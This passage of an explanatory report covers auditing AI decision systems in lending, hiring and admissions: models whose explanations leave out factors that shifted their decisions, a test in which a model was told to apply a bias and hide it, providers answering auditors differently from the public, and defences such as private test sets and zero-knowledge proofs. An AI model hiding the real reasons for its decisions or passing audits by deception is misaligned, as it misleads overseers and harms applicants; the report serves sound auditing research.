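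Grok mentioned demographic factors far more often than the other models. In admissions, it mentioned race in 67.5% of ordinary decisions, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and sometimes counted minority status in an applicant's favour. The search therefore found no unverbalized biases in Grok's admissions decisions, though this doesn't mean those decisions were fairer.

Training a model to reason did not clearly make it more likely to mention these factors. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary model built from the same base. Each had three unverbalized biases in lending, and each cited about 97% of the factors the researchers counted as significant. In an earlier study by Chua and Evans that used planted hints, reasoning models acknowledged 59% of influences and ordinary models only 7%. A model may be more likely to report an obvious hint than a preference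 it acquired in training.

### How reliable are these results?

The effects are small, and about a third of the 52 have confidence intervals that include zero. The intervals are too wide because they treat the paired versions as separate groups, so the inclusion of zero is less worrying than it would otherwise be. The exact sizes are less certain. Arcuschin and colleagues call them lower bounds, but a search that reports only effects above a strict threshold tends to pick those that chance has exaggerated. It may well miss real biases and still overstate some of those it finds.

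The loan and university applications were synthetic and not always realistic (one listed a janitor earning $156,564). The hiring task used real résumés but only one job description. Karvonen and Marks also left out detailed job requirements. Neither study tested a system that a particular employer or lender was using, and Karvonen and Marks's table shows that changing the prompt can change the results considerably.

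Language models proposed the factors, wrote the pairs and judged the reasoning. On 100 samples, the judge agreed with two of the paper's authors 84% of the time. In most of their disagreements, the judge marked a factor as cited and the authors did not, so the method probably missed some real unverbalized biases. The judge also sometimes confused mentioning a factor with giving it as a reason.

The 30% limit is arbitrary, but moving it would change few results because models mostly cited a factor either very often or hardly ever. Only 8% of factors had a rate between 20% and 40% in the flipped cases. Chance flips are a more serious problem because they lower the rate. If chance caused more than 70% of the flips, a model could cite a factor every time it mattered and still fall below the limit.

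The search can also miss biases. When Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply a bias and hide it, the search found 34 of 40 such biases. In five repeat runs on another model's loan decisions, it found a gender bias every time but a bias towards ethnic minorities only twice. It cannot find a factor that nobody proposed, and some proposed factors are hard to isolate. An age test for job applicants failed the quality check because adding jobs from twenty years ago also added experience. The lack of a reported age bias is therefore not evidence that age had no effect on the models' decisions.

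Another approach, used in *Would this change your answer?*, has an AI agent look for odd replies to real users' prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Each investigation costs about $1 to $2. The same study gave another agent tools for reading a model's activations, but they did not help it predict which edits would matter. Looking for odd replies does not require a list of factors to test, but a bias that changes three loan decisions in a hundred would be hard to notice this way because each reply can look normal.

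### Is an uncited factor unfair or unlawful?

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, and they treat each one as something to investigate further, not as a finding of discrimination. Some factors that a model leaves out of its explanation may be legitimate. For example, an employer with Spanish-speaking customers may have good reason to prefer applicants who speak Spanish.

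But a factor can also be a proxy for something else. Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the language test on four other models using Spanish, French, German and Mandarin. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had little effect, which suggests that the models were responding partly to ethnicity, not only to a useful skill. Mandarin had a clear effect in only one model. The tests were small and weren't corrected for multiple comparisons, so the evidence is weak.

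Whether a factor is lawful depends on what it is and how the organisation uses it, not on whether it appears in the model's explanation. American lenders may not discriminate by race, sex or religion, so an explanation that gave an applicant's religion as a reason for refusal would be strong evidence against the lender. Employment law also protects white and male applicants, and in 2025 the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that they need no more evidence than anyone else to prove discrimination. A preference for formal writing is harder to classify because it is not a protected characteristic but may disadvantage people who write in a second language. A lender would have to show why formal writing matters for repayment only where the law still recognises disparate impact.

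A refusal letter from an American lender must not leave out a principal factor, so copying a model's incomplete reasons into the letter can cause a legal problem. A factor that shifts the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points makes no difference to most applicants, so the average effect does not show that any particular letter left out a principal factor. To find out, an auditor would have to change that factor in the applicant's own file and run both versions through the model many times.

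## How can an auditor know that the tested system is the one in use?

An auditor who resubmits a refused application learns how the system responds on the day of the test, through the connection the auditor used. The original application may have gone to an earlier model, or to the same model with different instructions. This limits every input-output audit, because the result applies only to the system and version tested.

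### Why the answers may differ

Most differences between the tested system and the one in use have innocent causes. Providers update their systems often and do not always announce it. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT in long conversations with a simulated user drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. They compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 with another benchmark's August results, which used the same 14 opening prompts and the same model name. In August, harmful behaviour such as encouraging a delusion outweighed helpful behaviour about ten to one. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. Fourteen conversations are too few to measure the ratio precisely, but an audit published in August would have been badly out of date two months later.

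The public product can also differ from the developer interface (API), which programs use to send requests to a model. Researchers usually test through the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat product, while ChatGPT-5 showed less through the API. An auditor therefore can't correct for the difference by assuming that one route always gives worse results. Kirgis and colleagues reached the API through an intermediary, OpenRouter, which could have introduced further differences.

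Personalisation can also make the tested system differ from the one in use. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini paste the same questions into their own accounts. Asked to recommend five companies, models with no memory of a user included Tesla 93% of the time, while the users' accounts included it 35% of the time. The comparison also switched from the API to the product, so other differences between the two may explain some of the gap.

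A service may also run a different model from the one it names. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists smaller, compressed and fine-tuned versions among the possible substitutes, and notes that a provider may switch models unintentionally. A provider may also deliberately answer an auditor differently from the public. An outsider can usually see that the answers differ but not why.

### What an audit guarantees if the model changes afterwards

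*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) examines what an auditor can be sure of when the provider is uncooperative. The auditor knows what type of model the provider uses, such as a decision tree, and which group each possible applicant belongs to. The auditor submits some applications and records the decisions. The provider may then switch to any other model of that type, but the new model must give the same decisions on those applications because the auditor could submit them again.

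The auditor wants to limit how much the approval gap could change:

gap = P(approved, given group 1) − P(approved, given group 0)

The gap can be anything from −1 to 1. Godinot and colleagues measure the auditor's remaining uncertainty as the largest difference between the gaps of any two models that fit the recorded answers. If the model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of decisions, they prove that

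largest difference = 2 − (s₁ + s₀)

where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of each group that the auditor tested.

Suppose each group has 1,000 possible applicants. The auditor tests 100 from each and finds that the lender approves 60 in each group. A later model could keep those decisions but approve all 900 untested people in group 1 and none in group 0, for an approval-rate gap of 0.9. It could also do the opposite, for a gap of −0.9. The two gaps differ by 1.8, which matches the formula.

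The formula depends on how many people the auditor tests in each group, but not on which ones. With a completely flexible model, the decision about one applicant reveals nothing about the others. The auditor therefore can't do better than picking people at random from each group, even by choosing each person after seeing the previous decisions. A linear model is easier to audit because each decision narrows down the weights, which also apply to everyone else.

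A few hundred random applications still give a reasonable estimate of the current system's gap. The theorem concerns how much an auditor can infer from that estimate about a later model. Its extremes are unrealistic, since a lender that approved everyone in one group would lose money.

Godinot and colleagues also tried 500 configurations of four kinds of model on three public datasets, with an auditor who tested 10% of the cases. On the two larger datasets, simple models left little room for the gap to change. The most flexible tree-based models left close to the theoretical maximum on two of the three datasets. The most accurate configurations were mostly easy to audit, but in nearly every case the hardest ones to audit were within one percentage point of them in accuracy. An auditor therefore can't assume that a provider seeking accuracy will choose a model that is easy to audit. Godinot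 and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than black-box access.

### Checking answers against what the auditor already knows

An auditor with independent knowledge of the task can also judge whether the answers are believable. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) defines the auditor's prior as the set of models the auditor could reasonably expect to see. In the practical version of the method, the auditor defines this set using a private collection of cases with known correct answers.

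For the lender, these could be 1,000 old loans whose outcomes the auditor knows. The auditor submits the applications, calculates the approval gap, and checks how often the decisions disagree with the known outcomes. If good models for this task are wrong about 15% of the time, the auditor might set a threshold τ of 15%. Decisions that show no gap but are wrong 22% of the time would look suspicious.

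The chance of detecting altered answers also depends on δ, the distance between the known outcomes and the nearest set of answers with no gap. If δ is zero, answers can match the known outcomes and still show no gap between the groups, so the check detects nothing. If δ is as large as τ, any answers altered to remove the gap will reach the threshold. Between these extremes, the chance of detection depends on the ratio of δ to τ and on the number of questions.

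Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then measured "concealable unfairness", the most that a provider could hide without crossing the threshold:

concealable unfairness = |gap in the answers to the auditor − gap in the real decisions|

In experiments with US census data on employment and photographs of celebrities, unfairness gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points could stay hidden. When the researchers raised the number of questions from 100 to 5,000, the unfairness that could be hidden fell to zero only on an easy task, recognising whether someone in a photograph is smiling. Even good models make many mistakes on the harder tasks, so an auditor has to tolerate more errors, and some unfairness stayed hidden however many questions the auditor asked.

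An honest provider can also fail the check. The theory assumes that an honest provider's model always stays below the threshold, but in the experiments the team set the threshold at the error rate of the best model it had trained. A lender with a mediocre model, or one that had openly given up some accuracy to treat groups more equally, could fail. Loan records are a further problem because nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

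The auditor must keep the test cases private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the check offers no protection if the provider knows what the auditor expects, so a public benchmark is a poor choice for this purpose.

### Real users and unannounced tests

Data from real users are the most direct evidence of how a system treated the public. The Uber drivers' records, for instance, showed what the company had paid them. An auditor can also resubmit real users' inputs and compare the answers with those the users received. If they differ, the auditor's access does not reproduce what those users got, but the comparison won't show why. Recruiting users is slow and expensive. Long surveys also lose participants, so Wang, Ho and Koyejo had to limit theirs to 13 questions.

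To check whether a result has lasted, an auditor could submit the same 1,000 applications every month and count the decisions that change. The theorem by Godinot and colleagues is a reason to add new random applications each time, since stable decisions on the old ones may reveal little about the rest. Submitting 1,000 old and 1,000 new applications a month would take 24,000 queries a year, and the auditor still would not know what the system did between tests.

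Unannounced tests give the provider less chance to prepare. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues write that, under regulators' current practice, auditors must notify platforms in advance. Outsiders can test without notice through ordinary accounts, but they risk breaking the terms of service and losing the accounts.

### Comparing two interfaces

An auditor can check whether API results apply to the public product by sending the same questions to both. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, did this for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. They used new accounts with memory turned off, opened a fresh chat for every question, and submitted each question to both interfaces within seconds. They repeated everything five times and graded all the answers the same way.

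The repeats showed how much the answers varied by chance. Two attempts at a question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time in the chat product.

On average, the models scored 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat product. The gap reached 19 points for GPT 5.4 Thinking on one reasoning test. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant by 92.8% to 91.5% through the API, but lost by 90.8% to 93.9% in the chat product. An auditor who used only the API would have chosen the wrong model for people who use the chat product.

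Wang, Baumann and colleagues tried to reproduce the chat product's behaviour by adding publicly circulated versions of its hidden instructions to their API requests. For the five systems they could test this way, the average absolute gap between the API and the chat product fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the randomness and reasoning settings did not reliably close the gap either. The comparison shows that the two interfaces behave differently, but outsiders cannot tell whether the cause is a different model or something else in the product.

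Statistical tests for swapped models face a similar problem, because a flag does not prove that someone swapped the model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), one such test flagged a different model 78% of the time and a small change in the same model's randomness setting only 8% of the time. But it also flagged the same model 61% of the time when its reasoning effort changed between the lowest and highest settings.

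These tests also need a reference that the auditor trusts. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) builds a statistical fingerprint of each claimed model from a reference connection and checks whether another service matches it. The researchers tried this on 16 models from 10 families. The method can expose a reseller that supplies the wrong model, but it cannot show that the developer's reference connection matches the developer's public product.

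### Committing to one model

The cryptographic commitment that *ExpProof* uses to check explanations can also tie a lender to the model an auditor tested. Suppose the lender's model has three weights, 3, 0 and 4. The lender combines them with a long random number, runs the result through a public mathematical function, and gives the regulator the short code that comes out. The regulator cannot work out the weights from the code, and the lender cannot feasibly find different weights that match it. If the lender later changes the first weight to 3.1, the new model will not match the old code.

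An auditor who later sees the model and the random number can recalculate the code and confirm that this is the model the lender committed to. The calculation takes little computing power, but the lender needs a new commitment whenever it retrains the model. The commitment should also cover the cut-off and any overrides, since they affect decisions.

A commitment alone does not show that the model is fair, or that the lender uses it for real applicants. To show that it uses the model, the lender would have to attach to each decision a proof that the committed model produced it. This is practical for small models but slow for language models. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that takes 15 minutes on graphics processors to prove one output from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving the 2,000 answers in a test of 1,000 pairs would take about three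 weeks.

### Proving fairness without showing the model

These proofs are zero-knowledge proofs, like the ones in *ExpProof*. In a standard example, Anna has a red ball and a green ball, and her colour-blind friend Ben thinks they are identical. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. Anna then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and would have less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the balls differ, although he still doesn't know which is red.

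A lender could similarly prove that its committed model approves two groups in an agreed set of applications at rates within 5 percentage points of each other. Software turns the calculation into equations and produces a proof that anyone can check without seeing the weights. Unlike Ben, the auditor doesn't have to take part in repeated rounds.

In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) proved the gap in a model's approval rates between white and nonwhite applicants on 32,768 real US mortgage applications. They split the applications into 32 batches and proved each in about four seconds, or roughly two minutes in total. Checking all 32 proofs took less than two seconds. The proven gap was 6.2 percentage points, close to the 6.5 points in the full set of 102,477 applications. A published number determined which applications entered the sample, so that a bank could not pick favourable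 ones. When the researchers retrained the model, the old proof failed against the new version.

The researchers used their own model, which took only four facts about each applicant, and they had not yet built a separate commitment to its weights. One implausible loan-to-value figure prevented a batch from finishing, so they limited extreme values and retrained the model. This reduced the gap in the full set from 9.1 to 6.5 points, a change far larger than the sampling error. The auditor and the lender would therefore have to agree in advance on how to clean the data. Even then, a proof cannot show that the data were genuine.

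Zhang and colleagues' system handles much larger models. It calculates an upper limit on the gap from the model's weights and summary statistics about each group, without running the model on individual applications. For a network with 47 million parameters, a laptop took 343 seconds to produce the proof and 16 seconds to check it. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of 115 days for an earlier method on a network of similar size.

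However, the upper limits are far too high to use directly. A gap cannot exceed 1, but a network with a real gap of 0.138 got a limit of 98, and another with a gap of 0.007 got a limit of 55. Among models of the same design, lower limits tended to go with smaller gaps, so the score can help rank them, but it does not prove that a particular lender's gap is small.

Other systems prove that a decision is fair to an individual, for example by showing that changing a sensitive attribute would not change the decision. *Certified but Private* (2026) reports that the proving time of one such system, FairProof, grows exponentially with the number of neurons. According to Zhang and colleagues, FairProof needed several minutes for a network with only 130 parameters.

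A faster option is to run the audit on a secure chip that certifies which program it ran. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that this runs at almost normal speed, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken the protection on such chips.

### Secure rooms and restricted interfaces

Auditors can also examine a system directly without being able to remove it. In a secure facility, they work on computers that the provider controls, often with no internet connection. Through a restricted interface, they send queries to a protected environment and receive only approved results. Such access usually depends on a contract or legal powers that some regulators have.

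Several groups used some form of confidential access in 2025 and 2026, including the researchers who investigated OpenAI's escaped agents and the Stanford-led team that studied pymetrics. Social media researchers have used more standardised arrangements. For *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), Bekavac and Mayer worked from March to June 2025 in controlled environments that Meta and TikTok provide for research under the EU's Digital Services Act.

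Bekavac and Mayer checked whether these environments contained what users see. They used test accounts to record more than 4,000 posts from Instagram's Explore feed and TikTok's For You feed around the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, then searched for the same posts through the research interfaces. Up to about half of the posts were unavailable, and up to 83% of the accompanying data was missing. For one Instagram post, a user's browser received 236 pieces of data, while Meta's research interface supplied 100. Some limits allowed only about 1,000 requests a week. Both companies have since changed what they provide, so these figures may be out of date. An auditor in a secure environment still needs outside observations to check what is in it.

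Auditors given confidential access can also lose their own confidentiality. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) reports that TikTok can monitor everything researchers do in its virtual computing environment, and that its employees check larger queries by hand before releasing the results. An auditor who brought private test cases into such an environment could reveal them to the provider, which would defeat the check that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose. A regulator or another third party could run the environment instead, but the provider would then have to trust that party with its model.
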